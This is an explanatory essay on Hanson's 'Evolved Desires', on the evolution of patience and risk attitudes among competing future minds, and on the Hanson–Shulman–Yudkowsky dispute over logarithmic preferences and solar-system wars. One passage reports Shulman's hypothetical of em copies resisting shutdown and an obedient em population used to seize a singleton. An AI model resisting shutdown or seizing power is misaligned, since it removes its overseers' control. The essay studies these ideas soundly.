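# Hanson's "Evolved Desires": predicting the values of future minds from competition

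## What Hanson argued in 2008, and why

On 5 December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson published a short blog post, *Evolved Desires*, about what the inhabitants of the far future will want. He argued that if the future is competitive, we can already use the theory of natural selection to predict some of their preferences, in particular how patient they will be and which risks they will accept.

Hanson teaches at George Mason University. That autumn he was in the middle of a long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities so fast that it would overtake everyone else within days, a scenario they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the whole exchange, along with contributions by two guests, James Miller and Carl Shulman.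 Most of the chapters around *Evolved Desires*, which is chapter 40, are about the speed of AI progress. In this one, Hanson assumes that nobody overtakes everyone else and asks what sort of creatures would end up running things.

### A singleton or competition

Hanson opened with a choice between two futures. In one, roughly speaking, there is a singleton, "a single integrated power choosing the future of everything". In the other, rival powers compete, each looking for its own way to survive. The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart. A government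 of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, because it would still have rivals.

The choice matters because selection requires rivals. It also requires three other conditions, all of which appear in one of Hanson's examples. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to act as that person would. He called this an upload, later renamed an em, short for emulation. Ems can copy themselves. In the example, a number of ems work as contract lawyers.

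- **Variation:** one lawyer thinks a copy's life worth living even on a very low wage, while the others want more.
- **Inheritance:** each copy begins with the original's brain state, and so with the original's attitude to low wages.
- **Unequal success:** the undemanding lawyer keeps making copies until wages fall to her minimum, and the others lose their work.

A large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of one person, even if nobody planned it. A lineage is all the descendants of a single ancestor, together with the resources they control, so her copies and their resources form one.

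The process stalls if any one of these conditions is missing. If every lawyer had the same minimum wage, copying would not change what lawyers want. A singleton can interfere with the third condition by deciding who reproduces. In Bostrom's terms, it can reshape the "fitness function", the rule that links a creature's traits to its number of descendants. The outcome under a singleton therefore depends mostly on what the singleton wants, which a theory of selection is little help in predicting.

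Hanson thought the theory helps a great deal under competition. He wanted to use it to choose between a singleton and competition, and between different kinds of competition, which requires knowing where competition leads. He considered knowledge of "what creatures want" the most essential part of such a forecast. This reflects his approach as an economist, since economists predict behaviour from what people want, what they believe and what they can afford. Someone who knew every technology of the year 3000 would know what its inhabitants could do, but would also need to know what they wanted in order to predict their behaviour.

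In a post of 30 November, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky wrote that to him the future without a singleton was obviously the abhorrent one. He expected that agents able to attack one another would spend huge amounts on defence and deterrence and race to grab unclaimed resources, wasting most of the universe's potential for happy lives. Hanson conceded that a singleton might be desirable if we could pick the right sort, but he was wary of the total war that it might take to create one.

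### Three predictions about wants

Hanson's predictions are about the shape of a creature's utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for better ones, and an agent with one picks the option with the highest average number, weighted by probability. Suppose someone assigns 2 to tea, 1 to coffee and 0 to nothing. That person will prefer a guaranteed coffee to a 40% chance of tea, which averages 0.8, but will prefer a 60% chance of tea, which averages 1.2, to the coffee.

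Risk aversion is a willingness to accept a lower average outcome for more safety. Suppose a lineage can either have 100 copies for certain or toss a coin and have either 10 or 400. The coin toss averages 205 copies, so a risk-neutral lineage, which considers only the average, takes it. A lineage with logarithmic preferences values every doubling equally, so a tenfold loss outweighs an equally likely fourfold gain, and it takes the certain 100.

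*Evolved Desires* contains three predictions in these terms:

- **Discounting:** creatures that reproduce sexually should count a benefit one generation away at half its present value, whereas asexual creatures should not, though both should make a further allowance for population growth.
- **Local risk:** creatures should readily accept risks that strike the members of their lineage independently, because what counts is the lineage's total and it hardly matters which members supply it.
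- **Global risk:** towards risks that strike the whole lineage at once, creatures should have logarithmic preferences, and so be quite risk-averse.

Such a creature would dread a global catastrophe but worry only mildly about car accidents. It would be indifferent to a tournament between two of its own copies, because its lineage wins either way. Hanson thought existing mathematical methods were good enough to take this kind of work much further, and he recommended it to "mathy folks" as a way to contribute.

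### The war for the solar system

The third prediction was the contentious one and the reason for the post. Shulman had taken the opposite view in two private blog posts that November, and Hanson quoted from both. Shulman held that an evolved lineage would have a utility close to linear in its share of all the resources it could ever reach. He argued that if such a lineage destroyed all other life in the solar system before any colonization probes got away, it would gain nearly everything that physics allows anyone to have. The lineage would therefore value a 1% chance of that victory as much as peacefully splitting the resources with 99 others.

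This is alarming because the same solar system, with the same weapons, could be fairly safe or extremely dangerous depending on its inhabitants' utility function. Suppose each of a hundred lineages is sure of 1% of the whole under peace. A risk-neutral lineage that rates its chance of winning a war at 2% will prefer war, even though it sees a 98% chance of perishing. Now suppose the lineage has logarithmic utility and a loser keeps a millionth of the whole. Victory multiplies its peaceful share by a hundred. Defeat divides that share by ten thousand, or a hundred squared, so the utility lost in defeat is twice the utility gained in victory. This lineage goes to war only if it rates its chance of winning above two in three. If losers keep nothing, it goes to war only if it is certain of winning.

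Risk-neutrality does not make war inevitable. A hundred evenly matched lineages each have a 1% chance of winning, and since fighting destroys part of the prize, all of them would do better to divide it. The danger comes from a lineage that thinks it has an advantage and cannot get a treaty that gives it a larger share. The danger also grows if keeping the peace takes a lot of resources. Shulman compared war with a division free of transaction costs, but the guards and deterrents that worried Yudkowsky would reduce everyone's certain share.

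Shulman had given other reasons to expect trouble in an earlier guest post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint. He described millions of em programmers, all copies of one "Alice", who learn that a cheaper rival has made them obsolete and that the owner of their hardware is about to switch them off. He doubted that they would accept this without resisting. He argued that owners of capital would probably lose it unless they could reliably make ems obey to the point of self-sacrifice, and that anyone who could do so could use an obedient em population to set up a singleton.

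If Shulman was also right about risk, competition would produce the lineages most willing to gamble on exterminating the rest. That would be a strong argument for a singleton, and Hanson was answering it. In the comments under the post, he explained that he was responding to "confident claims by Carl and others" that evolution would lead to terrible wars over the solar system. He argued that it is not obvious that evolution would produce creatures who care about final outcomes at all, or that such creatures would be risk-neutral about those outcomes. Even if they were, he argued, they would have to be rather confident that this war was the last of its kind before they treated its stakes in a risk-neutral way, because a lineage has many other occasions to go extinct over the next trillion years.

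If Hanson's mathematics is right, his argument removes a premise that Shulman's argument needs, though it does not show that evolved creatures would be peaceful. Hanson relied largely on a theorem by the economist Hans-Werner Sinn for the mathematics.

### Where the idea came from

Hanson had been thinking along these lines since at least 1994, when he wrote an essay that emphasized speed. He reasoned that if children inherit values, then after enough generations a species should come to have the values that produce the largest sustainable population. Among humans, this process is so slow that other changes overwhelm it. The last few centuries of rising wealth, for example, span only about a dozen generations. A population of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make new brains and bodies, because a copy needs no childhood or schooling. Hanson concluded that cheap copying might once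 again make the Darwinian evolution of values a powerful force in history.

Hanson's 2008 predictions go back to 15 April 1997, when he wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) observed that a rich and powerful civilization dominated by people like us might be a glorious place, because those people would value what we value. He then asked, "But will our future descendants want what we want?"

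He pointed to two papers by economists. Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors do best when wealth reproduces asexually, each fortune growing out of itself. They found that the winners have logarithmic utility, are as patient as possible, and are Bayesians (they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability) whose beliefs are closest to the truth. Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart studied sexual reproduction. They found that in a stable population it should on average lead people to discount the future by a factor of two per generation, which fits historical interest rates. In tribal conditions the rate would vary with age and sex, with young men, for instance, discounting the future heavily.

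Hanson then expected that as people get better at exchanging information by means other than sex, the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would win out. He foresaw a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" and contrasted them with the impatient, optimistic, risk-taking young males of science fiction.

Hanson sent a second message under the same title less than three hours later. The first had said that sexual reproduction should lead to only slight risk aversion. Hanson (1997) used a paper by the economist Arthur Robson to correct this, saying that it should lead to very little aversion to risks that strike individuals separately, but strong logarithmic aversion to risks that are correlated across the population. He suggested that this might explain why people worry less about heart attacks and car accidents than about war, plague or ecological collapse. By that afternoon,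 he had made all three predictions that appear in the 2008 post. The later post added the choice between a singleton and competition, and an opponent to argue against.

In between, Hanson (1998) applied the method to space travel. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he modelled a wave of interstellar colonization to predict which colonists would be at its front. He concluded that they would be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, since anyone slower falls behind. He stated that this requires the colonists' values to be diverse or changeable enough, the colonies to be free to act on them, and the wave to have been spreading for long enough. He also assumed that all colonies were risk-neutral. This was a simplifying assumption in a model about something else, but it is a little surprising a year after the messages on logarithmic preferences and a decade before the dispute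 with Shulman.

### What the post leaves open

In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson wrote that some strategies for self-perpetuation "will tend to dominate the future", and his predictions concern how creatures weigh time and chance. Those predictions are compatible with a wide range of initial values, meaning the things that minds want for their own sake when competition among them begins. For example, an AI that wants to fill the galaxy with cathedrals can be as patient and as wary of catastrophe as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. Hanson did not claim that competition will replace whatever values we give to AIs, which would mean that our choice of values hardly matters. He gave no estimate of how long selection would take, and he mentioned AI only once, when he described an intelligence "artificial or otherwise" working out its own long-term preferences.

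The bigger reading has some support. When explaining local risk, Hanson wrote that creatures should care about the success of their lineage and shouldn't otherwise care which of their relatives bring it about. That comes close to a claim about what creatures ultimately want. Four days later, in another post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he described a world in which "a vast historical machine of impersonal competitive forces" sets the values of individuals, and he expected values to keep changing. Yet in the same post he described history as a steady accumulation of content, including beliefs and values, which each age inherits and adds to, so the starting point would still affect later values.

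More than a decade later, in *On Evolved Values*, Hanson said explicitly that with enough further evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, will likely simply value having more descendants.

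## How selection would shape patience and attitudes to risk

Hanson derives each of his three predictions by asking which inherited rule for making choices, such as how much to save or which gambles to take, makes its followers multiply fastest. Creatures can follow such a rule without knowing that it has this effect. Sinn (2003) pointed out in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* that we eat because we feel hungry, and few of us think about our energy reserves when we do.

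### Patience and the factor of one half

Suppose a 25-year-old mother carries a rare gene that inclines her to give up some food now so that her newborn daughter will have more at 25. The daughter gets half her genes from her father, so she has only a one-half chance of carrying the gene. The gene therefore spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother loses. Selection should then produce mothers who value a benefit one generation away half as much as the same benefit now. Over 25 years, that is a discount rate of ln 2 / 25, or about 2.8% a year.

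The anthropologist Alan Rogers worked this out in detail in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). He used a generation of 28.9 years, based on figures for Taiwan in 1906, and got a discount rate of 2.4% a year. He thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates after inflation.

Copying removes the factor of one half, because a copy carries everything the original does. A sexual lineage would value a benefit a century, or four generations, away at a sixteenth of its full value, while a copying lineage would value it in full. *Evolved Desires* therefore predicts that asexual creatures will have a substantial advantage wherever discounting matters. A patient lineage will make investments that its rivals reject because the benefits come too late. Hansson and Stuart (1990) had already reached a similar result in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, where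 selection favours agents who act as if they were adding up the welfare of present and future generations without discounting.

Even asexual creatures should discount for population growth and for the risk of death. A child who arrives now can have children by the time a later child arrives, so if the population doubles every generation, a child one generation from now is worth half as much. Discounting for growth has hardly mattered for humans, whose numbers grew at a rate close to zero over most of the last 1.8 million years. But if the population of ems doubled every month, a copy made next month would count for half as much as a copy made today, and ems would seem very impatient by our standards. Hanson calls creatures "patient" only in the sense that they discount no more than population growth and the risk of death require.

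Rogers also found that discounting should change over a lifetime. The value of a person's survival to a gene depends on how many children that person can still expect to have, a number that falls once adulthood is under way. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah and a standard mortality table, he calculated that a woman of 20 should discount the next five years at 5.9% a year, but the years from 35 to 40 at only 0.7%. Children should be patient, and older adults should fall in between. Men's rates follow a broadly similar course, but the age at which they peak depends more on when men in a given society tend to become fathers. In a 1997 message, Hanson credited both the factor of two and the pattern of age and sex to Hansson and Stuart, but they match Rogers's results. Rogers says that Hansson and Stuart left out sexual reproduction and looked only at preferences between generations.

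Economists have since found problems with the factor of one half. In *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, Robson and Szentes (2008) argued that Rogers's interest rate of about 2% does not follow from his model. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) explained one difficulty. A mother of 30 could make the same kind of investment in a newborn, who will be 30 in 30 years. The same reasoning would give her a rate of 2.3% instead of 2.8%, so no single interest rate can leave both mothers indifferent.

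In Robson and colleagues' model, a parent divides her resources between her own survival and her newborn's. If she reproduces sexually, she favours her own survival, because the newborn carries only half her genes. Adults then survive at higher rates, so they have more reason to wait. Under plausible conditions, sex therefore makes creatures more patient. This undermines Hanson's claim that asexual creatures are more patient than sexual ones. It does less damage to his prediction of asexual creatures' discount rate, which in the simplest models is population growth plus mortality.

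### Risks that strike members separately

In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) compared a creature that has three offspring for certain with one that takes an even chance of two or four. Suppose a lineage has a million members who all take the gamble, each tossing a separate coin. The lineage will almost always have within 0.1% of three million offspring. A million members who all chose the certain three would have exactly three million, so the two lineages grow at almost the same rate.

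If the coin paid two or five, the gamblers would average 3.5 offspring and soon outnumber the cautious lineage. In a large lineage, selection therefore favours members who maximise their average number of offspring and ignore the spread. Sinn suggested that this may help explain why people will risk their lives for their community, and why so many personal risks go uninsured. On his account, people mainly want insurance against risks that strike everyone together, which insurers find hard to cover.

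This risk neutrality applies to offspring, and it extends to money only if twice the money supports twice the offspring. A farmer with one field should refuse to bet it on a coin toss to win a second if the second would feed fewer extra children than the first. Sinn assumed that offspring are strictly proportional to money, which seems a fair approximation for software, since twice as many computers can run about twice as many copies.

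### Risks that strike everyone together

Now suppose that one coin flip per generation decides for the whole lineage, so that everybody has two offspring or everybody has four. The average is still three, but growth multiplies across generations. One good and one bad generation give each member 2 × 4 = 8 descendants, while two safe generations give 3 × 3 = 9. After 100 generations with equal numbers of heads and tails, the safe lineage is about 360 times as large. The two lineages have the same average size over all possible sequences of flips, but the gambling lineage's average depends on a few extremely lucky sequences that will probably never happen.

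Logarithms make this easier to analyse because they turn multiplication into addition. Write Q₁, Q₂ and so on for the growth factors of successive generations, meaning the number of offspring per member. After T generations:

ln(final size) = ln(initial size) + ln Q₁ + ln Q₂ + … + ln Q_T

The right-hand side is now a sum of many random terms. If they are independent, their average approaches the expected value of ln Q by the law of large numbers, so a lineage's long-run growth depends on that expected value. It is 1.04 for the gamble between two and four, and 1.10 for the certain three.

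Many real gambles combine independent and shared risks. In their survey *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) evaluate such gambles by taking the average number of offspring in each state of the world that the whole lineage shares, such as a drought or a good year, and then taking the expected logarithm across those states. This rule yields both of Hanson's predictions about risk, because it averages out independent risks before applying the logarithm to the shared ones.

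### Sinn's theorem

Mathematicians had known since the 1950s that a gambler who reinvests all winnings and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up ahead of a gambler who does anything else. Sinn wanted a stronger result, because one group can be ahead while a rival keeps a steady 40% of the population. He called a preference selectively dominant if, with a probability approaching one, the followers of every other preference dwindle to nothing relative to its own.

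The proof makes three main assumptions: no choice ever leads to extinction, so growth factors are always above zero; luck in one generation is independent of luck in the next; and all members of a population have exactly the same luck within a generation.

Population A maximises the expected logarithm of its growth factor, and population B follows some other rule. Sinn supposed that A's expected logarithm is higher in every generation by at least γ + ε, where γ and ε are positive numbers that can be as small as we like. The proof then goes as follows:

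1. Let X be the logarithm of A's size divided by B's size after T generations, minus εT. If X is above zero, A is more than e^(εT) times as large as B, and that ratio grows without limit.
2. The expected value of X is at least γT + c, where c is the logarithm of the ratio at the start. If B starts out larger, c is negative, but γT eventually outweighs it.
3. Because generations are independent, the variance of X is the sum of the variances for each generation. If each of these is at most δ, the total is at most δT.
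4. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often a random quantity can fall far below its expected value. Here it implies that the probability that X is zero or less is at most δT / (γT + c)².
5. The top of this fraction grows in proportion to T and the bottom in proportion to T², so the probability goes to zero.

As printed, Sinn's condition mistakenly limits the variance of the difference between the two growth factors, but step 3 requires a limit on the variance of the difference between their logarithms. The first limit does not guarantee the second, because a growth factor very close to zero has a very large negative logarithm. The proof works once the logarithms are put back into the condition.

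Sinn dealt with extinction separately. A lineage that accepts a 1% chance of extinction in every generation has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 generations, however fast it grows. He concluded that selection puts survival strictly first and that no extra growth can compensate for a repeated risk of extinction. Logarithmic preferences lead to the same choice, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

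### Three thousand gambles

In the comments under Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave an example that shows how misleading the average can be. An asexual species lives through 3,000 periods. In each period, a creature can either leave 100 offspring for certain or gamble on an even chance of leaving 1 or 1,000. All creatures that gamble in the same period get the same result.

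The gamble averages 500.5 offspring, about five times as many as the safe choice. Over 3,000 periods, a lineage that always gambles averages about 10^8098 descendants, while one that always plays safe is certain to have 10^6000. But a typical gambling lineage wins half the time. It multiplies by 1,000 in 1,500 periods and stays the same size in the rest, so it ends with 10^4500 descendants, fewer than the safe lineage by a factor of 10^1500.

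To finish ahead, the gamblers must win more than 2,000 of the 3,000 tosses, which has a probability of about 2.5 × 10^-76. The huge average comes almost entirely from histories in which they win about 2,997 times. Chebyshev's inequality gives a much looser bound, showing only that their chance of finishing ahead is at most 0.3%, but that is enough for a theorem about infinite time. Dai offered the example as a test of one of Hanson's formulas, but he agreed that it supports Sinn's mathematics.

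The safe choice takes longer to win when the options are closer together. In Brennan and Lo's coin-toss example, a lineage that gambles on having two or four offspring is still ahead of the safe lineage after 10 generations in 38% of cases. After 140 generations, it is ahead in fewer than 3%. For humans, 140 generations is about 3,500 years, but it might be a short time for minds that can copy themselves.

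Money compounds as descendants do, so the same reasoning applies to the investors Blume and Easley studied. The winners among them have accurate beliefs as well as logarithmic utility, and a simple bet shows why. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a winning bet on either side returns twice the stake. An investor with logarithmic utility divides their whole fortune between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. One who correctly believes heads has a 60% chance gains about 2% per toss in the long run, while one who believes it has an 80% chance loses about 8%. A risk-neutral investor who knows the true odds bets everything on heads and loses it all at the first tails. Patience also helps, because people who spend less have more to reinvest.

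### An exception, and some evidence from people

Robson and Robalino discuss a case in which the difference between shared and separate risks disappears. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes modelled a population that reproduces continuously, with fertility and mortality that do not depend on age. In this model, a shared gamble determines how fast the population grows for a while. A population that grows at 2% a year half the time and 4% a year the other half averages 3% a year in the long run, the same as one that grows at a steady 3%. Growth rates are already logarithms of growth factors, so varying them around the same average does not lower long-run growth.

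Once age matters, for instance because the young cannot reproduce, creatures should again usually prefer separate risks to shared ones, though there are exceptions. The special case therefore has little relevance to animals. It may matter more for software, because a new copy needs no childhood and can be copied again at once. But it covers only gambles on the speed of growth. A disaster that suddenly destroys half a lineage multiplies its size by one half, so the logarithm still applies.

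Shared disasters also affect patience. Robson and Robalino wanted to explain why people seem to discount the future by around 5% a year when ordinary mortality is only about 2%. They considered a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year and leaves 3% of the population alive. It adds about one percentage point to each person's annual risk of death. But long-run growth depends on the logarithm of the share who survive, which is about -3.5, so the catastrophe lowers the growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points and raises the discount rate by the same amount. They cite genetic evidence that our ancestors went through something comparable a little under a million years ago, when their numbers fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000.

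The survey also describes experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino on whether people today dislike shared risks more than separate ones. Each subject could stack up to 50 boxes, knowing that a laser would then fire at a random height. The subject earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral person would stack 25 boxes, but subjects playing alone averaged 19.5. They took slightly less risk when 30 other people faced the same laser, even when their own choice had no effect on what the others earned. The extra caution disappeared in a version where the subject did well when the others did badly.

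The effect was statistically significant and about as large as the difference in caution between men and women in the same kind of task. It fits the theory only loosely, because thirty strangers in a laboratory are not a lineage, and the experimenters had to assume that people bring to the laboratory a habit that evolved for larger groups.

### Inherited luck and mixed lineages

Sinn's model leaves out inherited luck. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, studied what happens when children inherit their parents' good or bad fortune, such as a productive foraging technique, and keep it until a new random draw replaces it. In their example, a gamble gives a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of no births at all. Without inheritance, the population grows at the average rate of 0.5%. If people inherit their luck and get a new draw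 only once a century on average, it grows at about 4.1%, because the few lucky families have lucky children and soon make up most of the population.

In this model, the size of the best outcome matters much more than its probability, so selection can favour a taste for long shots with very large prizes. Heller and Robson still expect creatures to avoid most gambles over resources, because extra resources bring fewer and fewer additional births. They suggest this combination explains why generally cautious people buy lottery tickets.

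The result depends on having many families whose fortunes are independent. Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 agents in 300 families, with everyone in a family sharing the same luck. When agents rarely moved between families, one or two families came to hold most of the population, which tended to die out when their luck changed. When agents moved more often, the population grew as the theory predicted. A lineage of ems with identical skills looks more like the first case, since a fall in demand for those skills would hurt all its members at once.

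Sinn also compared populations in which everyone makes the same choice, but a lineage can grow faster if its members choose differently. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, considered a safe option that gives one offspring and a shared gamble that gives either 4 or 0.25 with equal probability. If everyone plays safe, the population stays the same size, and if everyone gambles, it has no long-run growth either, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. But if half of them gamble, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and by 0.625 in bad ones, so in the long run it grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation.

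They found that the fastest-growing population contains a range of attitudes to shared risk. Its boldest members are risk-neutral and would value this gamble as highly as a certain 2.125 offspring. A member with logarithmic preferences would value it at exactly 1. The most cautious members are considerably more risk-averse than that and would value it at only 0.47. The model allows only one risky option at a time, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

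In Dai's example, a lineage would grow much faster by mixing. If about 45% of it gambled in every period and the rest played safe, its typical growth factor would be 167, compared with 100 if all of it always played safe. After 3,000 periods, it would have about 10^6671 descendants instead of 10^6000.

This works only if the lineage keeps producing both bold and cautious members. If bold parents had only bold children and cautious parents only cautious ones, each group would be a separate lineage, and the bold one would dwindle as Sinn's theorem predicts. A lineage of copies could maintain the mixture deliberately, by assigning some copies to the gamble and others to the safe option. Its members could then have very different attitudes to risk while the lineage as a whole maximised the expected logarithm of its size.

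## The dispute over logarithmic preferences

Shulman did not dispute Sinn's theorem but denied that it covered his case. The theorem describes what happens as the number of generations goes to infinity, whereas Shulman was thinking of a universe in which a lineage can reach only a limited amount of matter and energy, and one war might settle who gets it. He, Yudkowsky and Dai pressed Hanson on this and other points in the comments under the post, and Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint some of those comments.

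### A finite universe and a last war

Shulman read the proof as showing that a lineage will almost certainly die out if it forever accepts some risk of extinction in every generation in exchange for faster growth. Its average size across possible histories can still keep rising, but only if the few histories in which it survives contain astronomically large populations. Shulman argued that a finite universe has no room for such populations, so he stood by his claim that the winners of evolutionary competition would have a utility linear in their reproductive success over the whole history of the world.

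Shulman's summary covers only part of Sinn's paper, since the theorem itself excludes extinction. But a finite universe is a problem for the theorem too, because a result about infinite time doesn't guarantee anything by a particular date. In Brennan and Lo's coin-toss example, it takes about 140 generations before the cautious lineage is very likely to be ahead. By then it would have about 10^67 members for every one it started with, which is surely more than the reachable universe could support. Selection could outlast growth, though, because each lineage's share of the population can keep changing after the total stops rising.

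Hanson's reply relied on this longer timescale. Over a trillion years, a war for the solar system is one threat among many, so he saw no reason for a lineage to treat it differently from the rest. Even if its members knew that this war was the last, selection could not have given them a special attitude to last wars, because none of their ancestors had been through one. Hanson thought that a mind working out its very long-term preferences from its shorter-term ones would most naturally settle on logarithmic preferences for every timescale.

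Shulman answered that creatures with foresight don't need such a history. If they directly want as much total success as possible, they will adopt whatever short-term attitude serves that goal, so selection will not eliminate them in ordinary times. When circumstances change, they can adjust their behaviour at once, while creatures that rely on inherited habits must wait for mutation and selection. He added that his prediction of war assumed that everyone accepts current physics. If a lineage thought some technology might get around the laws of thermodynamics and provide unlimited resources, that possibility would dominate its calculations, and it would avoid any struggle that reduced its chances of obtaining them.

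Hanson objected that Shulman was assuming what he needed to show. A lineage that wants "total success" could still prefer either a certain 1% of the universe or a 2% chance of all of it. Foresight gives creatures flexibility but doesn't make them risk-neutral, since a lineage with logarithmic preferences about its final share can plan just as far ahead as a linear one and would still turn down the war.

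### Hanson's formula

Hanson also made a bolder claim, that a lineage's attitude to the final outcome hardly matters. Suppose a lineage's resources grow by a factor r₁ in the first period, r₂ in the second and so on, up to r_N. Let U be the value it places on its total growth by the end, and u the value it should place on growth in a single period. In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson wrote:

U(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(r_N)

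He asserted that for most choices of U, u is close to logarithmic when N is large. If so, even a lineage that was risk-neutral about outcomes at the end of time would be cautious in every war before then.

An example with two periods shows that the claim is false. A linear lineage has U(x) = x. If its resources double in both periods, they grow fourfold, so u(2) + u(2) must equal 4 and u(2) must be 2. If they double once and then stay the same, u(2) + u(1) must equal 2, so u(1) must be 0. But if they stay the same in both periods, u(1) + u(1) must equal 1, so no function u satisfies all three equations. The only continuous functions that turn products into sums are logarithms, up to a constant. The formula therefore assumes its own conclusion, however large N is.

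A correct calculation starts from expected utility. Suppose U(x) = x^a, where a is a positive number, and luck in one period is independent of luck in the next. Writing E for the expected value, we get:

E[(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N)^a] = E[r₁^a] × E[r₂^a] × … × E[r_N^a]

The lineage maximizes this product by maximizing each term. It should therefore value growth in every period at r^a, just as it values the final outcome. A linear lineage, with a = 1, should be risk-neutral at every step. Smaller exponents mean more caution, and logarithmic preferences are the limit as a approaches zero. In Dai's example, creatures choose between 100 offspring and an even chance of 1 or 1,000. A lineage should gamble if its exponent is above about 0.21, whether 3,000 periods remain or only one.

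Taking the logarithm of a utility function changes the attitude to risk that the function represents, so the logarithm of x^a ranks gambles differently from x^a. The formula looks plausible because the logarithm is a sum with one term for each period, and it ranks outcomes that involve no risk in the same order as x^a does.

When Hanson asked whether anyone had looked at his mathematics, Dai replied that he could not see how to derive the formula. Dai noted that for a linear lineage, doubling the growth in one period doubles the left-hand side of the formula but adds only a fixed amount to the right. Sinn's paper, which Hanson was relying on, also contains an equation that contradicts the formula. Sinn showed that a population's expected size is its initial size multiplied by the expected growth factor of each generation, so maximising the expected growth factor in every generation also maximises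 the expected final size.

Sinn's theorem still holds because it does not use Hanson's formula. The theorem establishes which lineages will almost certainly outnumber the others, while Hanson's formula was about how a lineage with a given final goal should behave along the way.

Since 1968, financial economists have been proving correct results of the kind Hanson wanted, called turnpike theorems. Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2011) explain in *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* that an investor with a distant horizon should invest almost exactly like someone with a power utility such as x^a, and logarithmic utility is only one special case. The right power depends on how the investor values money at very high levels of wealth. Suppose an investor's utility is ln x + √x/1000. When they have a few thousand dollars, the logarithm largely determines the value of an extra dollar, but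 above four million dollars the square root matters more. If their horizon is distant enough and their wealth can keep growing, they should invest like a square-root investor from the start.

A long horizon can therefore make people take more risk, the opposite of what Hanson expected. Guasoni and colleagues found that a fund manager who maximises the combined welfare of several investors tends, over long periods, to act on behalf of the least risk-averse one. The change can also come quickly. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, found that the difference between the two investors' strategies typically shrinks exponentially as the horizon lengthens.

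These theorems assume that growth never ends, and a limit on growth can make even a linear lineage cautious. Suppose the universe in Dai's example can hold at most 10^6000 creatures. A lineage that always plays safe is certain to reach that number after 3,000 periods, so it has nothing to gain from gambling. A finite universe therefore supports Hanson's position when a lineage has time to fill it safely, although Shulman brought it up to defend risk-neutrality. The argument doesn't hold if rivals are about to take the same resources, as in Shulman's war.

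### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky at first thought that a lineage with logarithmic preferences about its final size would have to be even more cautious in each period, valuing growth at the logarithm of the logarithm. Hanson answered that logarithmic preferences stay logarithmic when one divides a long period into short ones, and Yudkowsky accepted this. He had overlooked that each choice adds a fixed amount to size measured on a logarithmic scale, so there's no reason to take a logarithm again.

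He drew a more general lesson, which Hanson thought was probably right. A creature that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice should look for a scale on which each option adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For choices that multiply a population, this scale is the logarithm. But if one option squares the population and another reduces it to its square root, the logarithm no longer works. The two options cancel out, since a population of 10,000 goes to 100 million and back. Yet in powers of ten, squaring a population of 10,000 adds four, while taking its square root subtracts only two. The right scale here is the logarithm of the logarithm, on which squaring always adds the same amount that taking the square root subtracts.

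In his main reply, Yudkowsky assumed that Hanson's formula was correct. He argued that if linear and logarithmic maximisers both behave logarithmically from one period to the next, selection has no difference in behaviour to act on. Creatures that value the logarithm of their numbers for its own sake would have no advantage over creatures that are cautious only as a means to a larger total. Hanson would then have shown nearly the opposite of what he intended, because selection could not turn future creatures into logarithmic maximisers.

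This reply depends on the formula, which is wrong. Hanson could have answered both Dai and Shulman better without it. In Dai's example, the linear lineage gambles in every period and the logarithmic one never does. Selection can act on that difference, and by Sinn's theorem the linear lineage will almost certainly shrink relative to its rival. Shulman's point about foresight has the same problem. A far-sighted linear lineage could work out that playing safe would almost certainly leave it with more descendants, but it would still gamble, because it values a higher average number of descendants more than near-certain success.

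Yudkowsky's argument does hold wherever different goals lead to the same behaviour. For instance, if the universe can hold only 10^6000 creatures, both lineages play safe throughout, so selection cannot favour either.

### Contracts, and Hanson's fallback claims

Yudkowsky also objected, independently of the formula, that some options do not multiply a lineage's resources. He imagined an "intergalactic Warren Buffett" who accepts 10% of a lineage's resources now and promises to spend the same amount on recreating its members in a billion years. If such contracts were trustworthy, creatures with linear preferences might eventually make up most of the population, because they want greater numbers and would use these contracts to get them.

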